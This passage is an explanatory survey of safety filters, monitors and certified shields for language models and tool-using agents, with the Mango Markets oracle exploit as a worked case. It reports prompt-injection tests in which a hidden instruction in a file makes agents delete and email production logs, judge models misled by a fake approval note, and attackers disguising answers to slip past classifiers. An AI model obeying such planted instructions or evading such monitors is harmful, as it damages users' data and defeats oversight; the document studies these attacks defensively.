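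Tran and colleagues defend the labels by arguing that an activation also contains information about the request, so the opening words of an answer to a harmful request produce different activations from the same words elsewhere. This reduces the overlap, but it may also cause the barrier to detect dangerous topics instead of dangerous answers, and the filter would then interfere with harmless questions about those topics.

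*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a monitor for Anthropic's Claude models. Part of the monitor is a *linear probe*, which scores a response by a weighted sum of the model's activations. The researchers averaged the probe's scores over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token would not get a response flagged. They also gave more weight in training to the tokens most relevant to the verdict. The probe could then rate an opening as harmless even if the response turned harmful later. When the researchers removed these changes, the probe performed much worse.

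### Predicting where a response will go

Labelling early tokens as unsafe makes more sense if the aim is to predict what will happen next. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, adapt Hamilton-Jacobi reachability for this purpose. Let ℓ be 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text so far is offensive. They train a network to estimate

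V(h_t) = the minimum of ℓ from token t to the end of the response.

If V is zero or negative, the response will become offensive unless something intervenes. The model always picks its most probable next token, so each text has only one possible continuation. The network's output is still an estimate, because its input is only one token's activation at one layer. The full state contains stored vectors for every token at every layer and grows with the text.

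Karnik and Bansal trained V in two ways on five open models. One version works backwards through each response, so the value at each token reflects the tokens after it. The other gives every token the finished response's label, as SaP and BarrierSteer do. The backward version first flagged a response after 7 to 12 tokens on average, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29 for the other. The backward version typically gave 7 to 10 tokens of warning.

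The earlier warnings came with more false alarms. On Llama 2, the backward version caught 98% of offensive responses but flagged 25% of inoffensive ones, while the other version caught 96% and flagged 16%. SaP flagged more than 99% of inoffensive responses in this comparison. On one of the test sets, 14% of Llama 2's responses were offensive, and at that rate about six in ten alarms from the backward version would be false.

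When V falls too low, the steering method tries small random changes to the activation and keeps the one with the highest V. Unlike BarrierSteer, it limits the size of each change. But V predicts what the model will do without steering, so it cannot show that any change within the limit will avoid offensive text.

The backward version made 54 to 85% of otherwise offensive responses inoffensive, but it also reduced coherence somewhat. For example, one steered response included a question about how the reader would feel in the shoes of a snowstorm.

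### Larger models

The largest model in these steering tests is gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters. The backward version made 67% of that model's otherwise offensive responses inoffensive. Tran and colleagues tested models with up to 9 billion parameters and do not claim that BarrierSteer is ready for commercial use.

The evidence from larger models concerns detection. Cunningham and colleagues combined their probe with separate classifiers, and the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in real Claude traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, but none found a single method that got answers to all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Google has used similar probes with its Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) notes that probes can often detect problems earlier and with less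 computation than classifiers that read text.

These results do not show that steering would work on the same models. In Anthropic's system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate classifier, so most of its false alarms only add some computation. With a steering filter, a false alarm immediately changes what the model writes.

### From activations to harm

Tran and colleagues point out that later layers can still turn an activation inside the safe region into harmful text. Their tests on standard attacks would catch this only if the classifier used to judge the text flagged it as harmful, and the same classifier had labelled the training data. If it consistently misses a kind of harm, the region's boundary would not account for that harm, and the results would count it as a success. Karnik and Bansal's tests have the same weakness. Their classifier was trained to detect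 offensive language using about 58 million tweets, so polite instructions for fraud would probably pass.

Some harms are hard to recognise from the response alone. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get a model to disguise its answers, so a classifier given only the answer missed the harm. Uehara and colleagues' classifiers were least accurate on misinformation, at 69% on the small Qwen2 model and 95% on the larger Qwen3.5. Whether a claim is false depends on facts outside the conversation, which the model may not have learned.

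Harm also depends on what people do with an answer. A nurse and a poisoner can ask the same question about a lethal dose and get the same reply. The model's activations are then identical, so no region can separate the two cases.

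## Agents that act through software tools

A language model becomes an *agent* when a program lets it act by calling tools. The model picks a call, such as reading a file or sending a payment, receives the result and picks the next call, until the task ends. Some of the harm agents do is easier to define than harmful text. Checking whether a database still exists is more direct than checking whether a model's activations lie in a learned region. But software jumps from one state to the next, so there is no smooth function h for which a filter could limit the rate of decrease. Engineers instead list the actions permitted in each state.

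### Supervisors and shields

Control theorists developed this method in the 1980s for factories, traffic and communication networks. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, treat a process as a sequence of events, such as a machine starting, finishing or breaking down. A *supervisor* observes the events and can disable some of them. For example, it can keep a machine from starting but not from breaking down. The idea met resistance at first. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, recall a journal reviewer who said that finite automata "have no place in control engineering".

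Ramadge and Wonham's 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, has an example with two users who share one resource. Each user cycles through three states (idle, requesting and using), which gives nine joint states. Suppose the two must never use the resource at the same time. If the supervisor can delay the start of use, it only has to hold one user back while the other is using the resource.

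Now suppose that every request leads to use at a time the supervisor cannot control. If one user is using the resource and the other has requested it, or if both have requested it, a violation may follow at any time. Removing these states as well, as a discrete version of a stopping distance, leaves five safe states. The supervisor must then block a request unless the other user is idle.

The general procedure removes every state from which an uncontrollable event can lead to a forbidden or removed state, and repeats until nothing changes. Ramadge and Wonham proved that there is always a single least restrictive solution, as long as the supervisor can observe every event. The procedure is difficult to apply because the number of joint states grows quickly as machines are added. Wonham and colleagues point out that ten machines with five states each have about ten million joint states.

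In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied the same idea to learning agents. They compute a *shield*, a safety filter for discrete actions, from the safety rules and an *abstraction*, a simplified state that stands in for a much larger one. They assume the environment always responds in the worst way the abstraction allows. The shield either gives the agent a list of permitted actions or replaces a forbidden choice with a permitted one.

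One example is a 100-litre hot-water tank whose valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds and lets in up to 2 litres per second. The shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because another 6 litres could fill it. The abstraction contains only the water level and the recent valve settings, so the agent has to learn how much energy the heater uses by trial and error.

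### A limit on the probability of harm

Tool calls sometimes fail or misfire at random, so a shield that rules out every possible path to harm may forbid almost everything. A designer can instead limit the probability of harm, but then there may be no single least restrictive shield. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a very small example.

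Suppose a coin flip sends an agent to server A or server B, each server offers one action that certainly causes harm, and the chance of harm must not exceed 50%. An agent that takes the harmful action only on A stays within the limit, and so does one that takes it only on B. A shield that never interferes with a safe agent would have to permit the action on both servers, but then an agent that takes it on both would cause harm every time. Any shield that enforces the limit must obstruct some safe agents, so the designer has to choose which ones.

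### A certificate for any model behind the shield

Baheri and Wei (2026) build a shield of this kind for language models in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They replace the agent's full state, which includes everything in its transcript, with a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether a person has confirmed the change.

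The inputs are types of tool call. The forbidden set contains the states in which irreversible harm has occurred, and once the system enters this set, it never leaves. One action, HALT, is always permitted. It hands control to a person and ends the task. The method assumes that halting is safe from every state outside the forbidden set.

The designer needs to know how likely each call is to lead to each next state. Baheri and Wei estimate these probabilities from logs of earlier tasks. For each combination of state and call, they consider every set of probabilities within a distance β of the estimate, where

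β = √((2/n) ln((2ᵏ − 2)R/δ)).

Here n is the number of observations used, k is the number of possible next states (at least two), R is the number of combinations to cover, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probabilities lie outside the range for at least one combination. The distance adds up the differences over all next states, so probability that moves from one state to another is counted twice, and at most β/2 can move to a more dangerous outcome.

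The computation then works backwards from the end of the task. Let V_k(s) be the worst-case risk with k calls left. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT. In unsafe states V₀ is 1, and in all others it is 0. For the remaining states,

V_k(s) = the maximum of Σ q(s′)V_{k−1}(s′),

where the maximum is over all permitted calls and all probabilities q within the allowed distance. Control theorists call this *robust value iteration*.

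Suppose we estimate from logs that a call has a 1% chance of causing harm and otherwise leaves the state unchanged. With R = 80 and δ = 0.05, about 10,000 observations of the call give β = 0.04, so the computation uses a 3% chance of harm. Making the call ten times would have a certified risk of 26%, although the true risk is under 10% if the 1% estimate is right. If the limit is 5%, the shield has to forbid the call.

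The main algorithm chooses which actions to forbid by first permitting everything, then removing one action at a time until the certified risk is within the limit. It gives priority to actions whose removal lowers the risk a lot and that a competent agent would rarely need. It always finishes, because a shield that permits only HALT has zero risk.

The formula has no term for the language model because it covers the worst case, in which the controller always makes the permitted call most likely to lead to harm. The bound therefore holds even if the model uses the whole transcript, chooses at random or follows an attacker's instructions. An operator can replace the model without recomputing the certificate if the tools, environment, permissions and definition of harm stay the same, and if the environment responds to a call in the same way whichever model makes it.

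*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) instead learns the probabilities of moving between abstract states from the agent's own behaviour. Its monitor intervenes when the predicted chance of staying safe falls too low. This prediction can be less pessimistic because it reflects what the agent usually does. But an agent running a new model may behave differently, so the operator would need new data.

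Baheri and Wei's result is weaker than forward invariance because it limits the probability of harm during a task of T calls, with 95% confidence based on the logs, rather than ruling harm out. If every task carried a 5% risk, the chance of at least one harm in 100 independent tasks would be over 99%. The fishery with a random disease had the same problem.

They checked the bound on a grid of 49 cells, where they could calculate the true risk. With a limit of 10%, one shield had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. They then built 200 more shields from separate sets of simulated logs, and the true risk was below the certified risk in every case.

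Part of the gap comes from how Baheri and Wei use the logs. An agent's choices depend on earlier results, so the number of times each call appears is random, and the usual formula for a fixed sample size doesn't apply. They therefore decide in advance how many observations of each call to use and discard the rest. On the grid, this made the shield forbid 50.5% of state-action pairs instead of 25.5%.

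### The file-system test

The main test is a simulated file system with six actions: read, change permissions, write, delete, send and HALT. The agent has to obtain confirmation and then make an authorised change to a production directory. It can cause harm either by giving itself access to the directory before confirmation and then writing or deleting there, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message.

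The logs came from 4,000 tasks performed by a competent scripted agent that never did either. Baheri and Wei built five shields from the logs and ran an adversary behind each one. The figures are averages over 200 repetitions.

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm caused by an adversary | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None given | 0% | 80.2% |
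| Treat estimated probabilities as exact | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certify only the scripted agent | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

There are 96 pairs, so their shield blocks about four and the count rule about 77. The scripted agent succeeded in 99% of tasks behind every shield, so the count rule did not hinder it. However, the rule would block a different agent that took an unusual but harmless route.

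The method can forbid a hazard that never appears in the logs because engineers list in advance every state that each call could lead to. If a call has too few observations, the computation allows any probabilities over that list, so a call that might cause harm gets the worst possible value. The method uses the logs only to identify which listed outcomes are unlikely. If the engineers leave out a possible outcome, the guarantee fails.

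Next, Baheri and Wei used the same shield on language models without rebuilding it. They tested three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models from 2024, each at two levels of randomness. With the scripted agent, this made seven controllers, each of which ran 150 tasks. In 39 of these tasks, the first file the agent read contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. When the shield blocked a call, the program prompted the model again, and after four blocked calls in a row it halted the task. The table shows four of the controllers.

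| Controller | Harm without shield | Harm with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven controllers caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded tasks. By itself, this result is compatible with a true harm rate of up to 2% for any one controller, or up to 0.29% averaged across all seven.

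The 3-billion-parameter model tended to change permissions before asking for confirmation. It succeeded more often with the shield because, when the shield blocked that call, it went back and got the confirmation. It could not have done this if the first blocked call had ended the task. The smallest model in the table always began with the same forbidden call and never got past it, so it was safe but achieved nothing, like a robot in deadlock.

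The largest of the three caused harm only when attacked. Without the shield, the hidden instruction worked in 31 of 39 tasks. The shield blocked one delete call in each of the 39 tasks, and the success rate didn't change.

These models are far weaker than current ones. The theorem still applies to current models if every call available to them is one of the listed actions, because it covers even the worst possible controller. However, a stronger model is more likely to find a call whose effects the engineers described wrongly.

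### When the abstract state leaves something out

Everything so far assumes that, given the few true-or-false facts and the next call, the rest of the transcript does not affect the probabilities of what happens next. This is the *Markov assumption*. For the tank with the slow valve, satisfying it required adding the inflow to the state.

Suppose the engineers forget to record whether the agent has confirmation. Writing to the production directory completes the task after confirmation but is harmful before it. The shield cannot distinguish the two cases, so any set of actions it permits will be wrong in at least one of them.

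Baheri and Wei test the assumption by checking whether the next state depends on the previous state as well as the current one. With all the facts included, none of the 15 state-action pairs with enough data failed the test. When they removed the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 testable pairs failed, so the test can detect at least one serious omission.

However, the test cannot show that nothing is missing. It covers only situations that occur in the logs, and it looks back only one state, so it may miss a dependence on something earlier. Looking further back requires more data. Adding the previous action left the test on the grid with too little data for any of the 160 pairs it had covered before.

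A small dependence on hidden history does not destroy the guarantee, but it can be expensive. Let η be the largest difference, in the same distance as β, that history can make to the probabilities of the next state. Each call can then shift up to η/2 of extra probability toward harm, so over T calls the certified risk rises by at most

Tη/2.

The file-system tasks last at most ten calls, and the largest difference that Baheri and Wei measured was 0.08. If that were the true η, the penalty could be as high as 0.40, eight times the risk limit of 0.05.

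The measured difference of 0.08 is not evidence of a real dependence. Shuffling the records of the previous state removes any real effect, yet the difference still reached about 0.20 by chance. The calculation shows how sensitive the certificate is, but the 40% figure is not an estimate of the agent's risk.

The assumption is hard to confirm by testing. To keep the penalty within 0.05 over ten calls, η must be at most 0.01. Random variation in this test is about twenty times as large, so the test could easily miss a dependence that reaches this limit. Engineers therefore need other reasons to believe that the state is complete, such as knowledge of how the software works. Whether anyone can know ordinary software that well is part of a wider dispute about world models.

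### When stopping is dangerous

The shield in the file-system test can always fall back on HALT because files don't change when the agent stops. In robotics terms, the system is passively safe, unlike a moving car, which keeps going when its controller does nothing.

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue that most filters for language models don't account for this difference, because they respond to danger only by refusing. Their alternative, ReGuard, learns both when to intervene and what to do instead. It estimates the safety margin that Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes. If the agent's next action would make that margin negative, ReGuard replaces it with the action that has the highest estimated margin.

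ReGuard started as a language model with one billion parameters and was trained by reinforcement learning in simulators. In the driving test, it reads a text description of the car's position and the obstacles, then chooses to steer left, steer right or go straight. The car has no brake, so if the model refuses, the car continues on its course. ReGuard reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best general-purpose model tested, succeeded in 39.5%. A controller trained in the same way but given the car's exact position and heading succeeded in 85.2%, so learning from text lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points.

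A failure rate of 18.8% is far from a guarantee, and Pandya and colleagues do not offer a proof. ReGuard also overestimates its ability to recover. It had classed as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which it then failed to recover.

Another filter checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped if it would. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation before the crash. Runs reached the goal no more often than they did without a filter. Adding a good recovery policy barely helped, because the filter usually detected the danger too late to steer away.

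In the shopping test, the agent has to bring a cart under a $50 budget before checkout and has time to remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded on seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o, while the original small model succeeded on five. Eight carts are too few to show much about the size of the improvement.

Refusing to act fails here too, because the checkout goes ahead anyway. Stopping would be safe if it also cancelled the purchase. The danger depends on what continues after the agent stops, whether the system is physical or digital. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues give the example of a household robot that turns on a stove and then leaves the kitchen for another task. Halting the robot at the front door leaves the stove on, so a safe HALT would have to include turning off the stove.

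In simulated household tests by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, asking the agent to reconsider reduced unsafe behaviour by 65%, and the agent still completed 80% of the tasks it completed without a monitor. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it completed fewer tasks than when it was asked to reconsider. ReGuard can help the agent recover where neither response is enough, but it needs a simulator that shows the consequences of each action. The shield for the file system needs only logs and a list of possible outcomes.

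### Rules that blocking cannot enforce

A HALT action also can't make an agent do something it is required to do later. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, considers the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A filter has to allow or block the payment before anyone can tell whether the confirmation will come. If it allows the payment, the agent may never confirm it, but blocking the payment also obstructs agents that would have followed the rule. Ray proves that a filter that acts before irreversible calls, and never interferes with a compliant agent, can enforce only safety properties, so it can't enforce the payment rule, which is a liveness property.

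Some safety rules are also hard to enforce because checking them requires judgment. A program can add up transfers and block one that would exceed a daily limit, but a rule against emailing personal information requires a person or a model to judge the email, and that judgment can be wrong. When Ray added a short note to the input of 11 language models used as judges, claiming that an administrator had approved the request, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of them.

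Blocking a call also changes what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks that included attacks. A filter reduced the attacks' success rate from 4.7% to 0.4%. But it blocked 78% of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without the filter and 5 succeeded only with it. Baheri and Wei's bound accounts for these changes in behavior because it covers every sequence of permitted calls. But their logs can't be used to predict how often a new model will complete its task, and the smaller Qwen models reacted to blocking in very different ways.

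*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to avoid the problem by checking the agent's plan before it makes any calls. The agent writes its plan in a simple formal language, including what it will do after each possible result. A theorem prover then checks every path through the plan. For example, an airline forbids cancelling a reservation if the passenger has flown part of the trip. If a plan cancels without checking for this, the prover rejects it and the agent has to revise it.

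A checked plan can also include obligations. One benchmark requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. A filter on single calls cannot make the agent do this, but the prover can check that every successful path through the plan includes this read.

The agent may still depart from its plan, so a monitor also checks each call. If the monitor blocks one, the plan provides an alternative. Tests by He and colleagues covered four language models and 207 tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, the agent completed 88% of the airline tasks without breaking a rule, compared with 56% for the best competing method. On online retail tasks, the figures were 90% and 47%. On long tasks with files and documents, even the agent with a plan completed only 19%.

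When GPT-5.4 mini worked from checked plans without a monitor, it still broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks. With the monitor, none of the four models broke any rule. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a similar result for a system that checks the order of tool calls with a logical solver. Compliance rose from an average of 81% to 100% for agents based on closed commercial models.

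Perfect compliance follows from the design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that He and colleagues use to count violations. Those rules may not be right, however. A language model drafted them from the written policies, and the researchers corrected them by hand, which took a few hours for each benchmark. While auditing the results, they found that some rules were wrong and others were missing. Until they added a missing rule, an agent could have broken it without the monitor recording a violation.

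## Whether guarantees hold in open software and social systems

On 11 October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg emptied Mango Markets, a lending and trading program on a blockchain, without breaking its collateral rule. The program let people borrow up to a limit that depended on the value of their collateral, and it checked the limit before every loan. The check worked as written, but Eisenberg had changed the price the program used to calculate that value.

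### A correct rule and a manipulated price

The CFTC, the US derivatives regulator, describes the trades in its complaint, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Avraham Eisenberg* (2023). Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts with $5 million each. He used one to buy over 400 million swaps, contracts whose value follows the price of Mango's token, MNGO, and the other to take the opposite side of the trade. At about 4 cents each, the swaps amounted to a $19 million position.

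Mango got the price of MNGO from an *oracle*, a program that averaged the prices on three outside exchanges. Eisenberg bought MNGO on all three. Few people traded the token, so on one exchange, just over $75,000 of purchases raised the price from 4 to 45 cents. Within half an hour the oracle's price had reached 54 cents, and Mango valued the swaps at over $200 million. Eisenberg borrowed $114 million against them, nearly everything Mango could lend. The price then fell to 2 cents, leaving the swaps with a loss of about $9.5 million, almost twice the deposit behind them.

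Other official figures for the loss differ slightly. The SEC's *Avraham Eisenberg* puts it at about $116 million, and prosecutors put it at about $110 million. Eisenberg returned about $67 million and kept $47 million under a deal that Mango's token holders approved.

Let V be the value that the program assigns to the collateral, R the amount that selling it would bring in, and D the debt. The program kept V − D at zero or above, but lenders lose money when R − D is negative. The missing state variable is R, the disturbance is the buying on outside exchanges, and the missing bound is an upper limit on V − R. If V − R is never more than m, a program that requires V − D ≥ m keeps R − D ≥ 0. In this case m was about $200 million, more than Mango had available to lend, so the corrected rule would have blocked every loan against such a position.

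A designer could have made m smaller by limiting how much of a thinly traded token counts as collateral. One of the three exchanges normally traded at most 3.2 million MNGO a day. Eisenberg's swaps corresponded to about 475 million MNGO, nearly five months of trading on that exchange.

Eisenberg called the trades legal and said they were "using the protocol as designed". In 2024 a jury convicted him of fraud and market manipulation. The next year Judge Arun Subramanian threw out the commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. He also acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, the judge found no evidence that Mango's "borrow" function required anyone to repay. Prosecutors replied on appeal that Mango's user guide required borrowers to pay interest and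 keep a "health ratio" above zero.

The ruling does not mean that everything code permits is lawful. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court judged the trades on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, not by Mango's rules.

### The case for guarantees in the open world

Some researchers want to extend proofs of safety to AI systems that act in open environments like this one. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose three components:

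- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world outside it;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model, or a bound on the probability that it fails.

For vehicles, these correspond to the dynamics, the forbidden set and the method of checking the barrier condition. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot justify deploying very capable systems in critical roles, because tests cover only some of the situations a system will encounter. A proof covers every situation that the world model allows, and other people can check it without trusting whoever built the system.

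Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, start from control theory. They object that most safety work on language models judges single outputs, although harm often develops as a person reacts to the AI and the AI reacts in turn. They model this exchange as a game. Let z be the state, ℓ(z) its distance from failure, u the AI's action and d the person's response. In simplified notation, the safety margin of a state satisfies

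V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over u of min over d in D(z) of V(z′)},

where z′ is the next state and D(z) is the set of responses the designer considers possible. If V(z) is zero or more, the AI has a strategy that avoids failure whatever the person does within D(z). This is Hamilton-Jacobi reachability in discrete steps, with the person in the place of the wind. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using a state that the AI has learned, since nobody can write down the state of a conversation by hand.

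The largest public attempt to build such guarantees is *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA originally planned a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use world models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents. The aim was a quantitative guarantee like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aircraft. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications as intended uses.

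In late 2025 ARIA shifted the programme's effort away from its planned work on machine learning, which included building models of complex real-world systems, and toward tools for writing and checking proofs. *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes an open-source toolkit with which many AI agents could quickly produce formally verified products. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, and ARIA still has to turn its existing tools into infrastructure that others can use.

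The new targets are easier to prove things about. A chip's designers can state exactly what it should compute, but nobody can describe how patients respond to a drug with the same precision. Success with chips would therefore be little evidence that a gatekeeper could supervise a clinical trial.

### Whether a manageable state is enough

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, while the threats people most want to prevent are in the physical world. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require a model of what it does inside a human body and measurements of the body's starting condition, both of which Dickson considers out of reach.

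The philosopher James Fetzer had argued more generally, in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), that we can prove facts about an algorithm but can learn only by observation how a physical machine will behave when it runs the program.

In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, the world model can be inexact. It can allow a range of outcomes, and the proof holds as long as the real outcome falls within that range. The robust filter for the truck used the same idea. But a wide range can make it impossible to guarantee safety. In the fishery example, no stock was safe in the worst case when the growth coefficient could lie anywhere between 0.28 and 0.52. A model that reflected all our uncertainty about the human body might allow such a wide range of outcomes that a verifier would approve no DNA sequence.

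A designer can instead make a narrower claim, for example that a synthesis machine never makes a sequence on a list of known pathogens. A program can check that claim completely because it is about strings of letters. The claim doesn't cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) collected some of the best evidence on this dispute in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three systems whose developers had proved them correct and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. None of the bugs were in the verified protocols, and most were at the boundary between verified and unverified code, where the proofs relied on assumptions about things like the network or the file system.

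Both sides can cite this result. As Fetzer would have predicted, the proofs did not make the whole systems correct. But they removed a class of errors common in ordinary software and left a much smaller area to search for the rest.

Dickson also doubted that AI would soon help much with the hard part. AI systems have since become very good at proving theorems, so the effort that proofs require is a weaker objection than it was in 2024. The objection about models remains, because a better prover would have correctly proved that V − D stays above zero but would not have shown Mango's developers that R was missing.

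### Whether anyone can bound an opponent

A robot's motor limits how hard it can accelerate, so nearby robots can plan for the worst case. Eisenberg's only comparable limit was money, and Mango's developers could not know how much he had. The sum he needed also depended on how many other people were selling MNGO that evening. In a chat quoted in the complaint, Eisenberg called this the plan's main uncertainty.

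Bajcsy and Fisac use a set D(z) to limit the opponent to responses that the designer considers plausible. The guarantee covers only the responses in that set. If D(z) includes everything a person could do, almost every state may be unsafe, because people can hurt themselves whatever an AI system writes. A set built only from what people did in past conversations omits the responses of an attacker who has studied the filter.

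D is easier to specify for software than for conversation, because a program can limit the calls it accepts. If it accepts only six types of call, D contains just those six. The log-based certificate for tool-using agents relies on this to cover any language model behind the shield. A fixed interface doesn't restrict actions taken outside it, however, and Eisenberg made his decisive purchases on other exchanges.

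Other AI agents can also change the dynamics, which is a problem for any certificate based on testing agents alone. Suppose an agent uses a tool call to ask a second agent to review a change, and in the logs the reviewer approves 2% of harmful changes. A certificate with a margin for error might allow for 4%. If the reviewer starts to copy careless agents around it and the rate rises to 40%, the certificate no longer applies, even though the tools, permissions and code haven't changed. This resembles the Lucas critique, except that the agents react to one another rather than to a policy.

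A shield that blocks a forbidden call doesn't have this weakness, because it blocks the call no matter how many agents attempt it. A designer who treats other agents as part of the environment should therefore bound what they can do rather than what they usually do.

### Whether a safe action always exists

A filter needs at least one permitted action in every state. For software, the obvious choice is to stop, but critics of guarantees point out that stopping can also cause harm. Mango's operators paused the platform in response to the trades, but the money had already been withdrawn.

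Even an early pause can be dangerous for a lender. Suppose a borrower owes $80 against collateral worth $100, and the price is falling by 5% an hour. Normally the program would sell the collateral while it still covers the debt. If someone pauses the whole program for six hours, the collateral will be worth only about $73.50 when it restarts, and the lenders will have lost money. Pausing new loans while sales continue would have been safer, so designers have to specify what a pause does to each part of a program.

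Defenders of guarantees reply that designers can build a safe fallback in advance. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes the standard arrangement, in which a complicated controller runs the system while it behaves well, and a simple, verified controller takes over before the system reaches a state from which the simple one can't recover. This works only if recoverable states exist and the switch comes early enough. Designers of a lending program can meet these conditions by keeping loans small relative to collateral. In an economy with high inflation, the viability kernel may be empty, in which case no fallback can keep the economy within all its limits.

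An agent whose fallback is to hand a decision to a person is safe only if that person is available and has time to act.

### Whether harm is a set of states

Eisenberg's case also shows how hard it can be to agree on what counts as harm. A jury and a judge reached different conclusions about whether the same transactions were fraud. They disagreed partly about what "borrow" meant, which no record of balances could settle. Honest loans, theft and a rush of withdrawals after bad news can each empty a lending pool, and the balances may be identical in all three cases.

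Adding history to the state partly solves this. If the program records who traded what and when, a rule can distinguish a price that rose over a year from one that rose in half an hour. But history doesn't include intent. The two accounts were anonymous, so the program didn't show that one person was on both sides of the trade, and it had no field for whether that person meant to repay.

The designer can often avoid the question by choosing a different forbidden set. A rule that keeps R − D at zero or above protects lenders from both thieves and honest borrowers with bad luck, without requiring a judgment about fraud. This is the strongest reply to the claim that harm is too vague to express mathematically. Dalrymple and colleagues also do not require a complete definition of harm, since a specification can cover particular dangers.

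The reply is weaker for harms that depend on consent, fairness or trust. A lender that refuses everyone from one neighbourhood may never lose money, but whether it has wronged them depends on its reasons and on the law. ARIA funded six teams, with backgrounds including economics, law and philosophy, to study how specifications and verification could fit social values and governance. Their work can help people decide who should write a specification and how to challenge it, which matters because verification does not check whether the specification itself is right.

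### Guaranteeing less

When the full state is unknown, a designer can still prove guarantees about the part of the system that people control. Suppose Mango had limited total withdrawals to 5% of its $114 million in any hour. If its operators had needed three hours to notice the problem and pause withdrawals, it would have lost at most about $17 million. The proof uses only the program's own balance and clock, so it holds whatever happens to the price of MNGO. The limit must apply to the whole pool because anyone could get around a per-account limit by opening many anonymous accounts.

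After alarming news, the first people to withdraw would use up the hourly limit, and everyone else, including honest users, would have to wait. The guarantee is also weaker than the original aim of never losing deposits, but unlike that aim, it doesn't depend on how strangers behave.

*Runtime monitoring* can preserve a stronger guarantee while its assumptions hold. *ModelPlex* (Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, 2016) derives a test from a model that has been proved safe. While the system runs, the test checks whether the model allows the change from each measurement to the next. If it doesn't, a fallback controller takes over.

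A monitor for Mango could have checked that prices on the three exchanges were close. At the peak, they were $0.13, $0.45 and $0.91, so the highest was seven times the lowest. A program that suspended lending whenever the prices differed by more than 20% would have blocked the loan. Using the median instead of the average would have helped much less, since the median was still $0.45.

This is hindsight, and a trader who knew about the check could have raised the three prices together. That would probably have cost more, because each exchange had its own sellers. A monitor can also test only what it can measure, and it has to act in time. Eisenberg borrowed as soon as the price had risen, so an hourly check would have come too late, but a check before each loan would have been in time.

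Larger systems contain many components with different designers, and proving a property of all of them at once is rarely practical. *Assume-guarantee contracts* divide the proof by component. *Contracts for System Design* (Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues, 2018) gives the general theory. A contract is a pair (A, G), in which A is what a component assumes about its surroundings and G is what it guarantees if A holds. Combining two components requires checking that the guarantees of each, together with what is known about the outside world, imply the assumptions of the other.

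For Mango, the contracts might have looked like this:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | The three exchanges report their latest prices | The output is the average of those prices |
| Lending program | The oracle's price is close to what the collateral would sell for | Collateral covers every loan |

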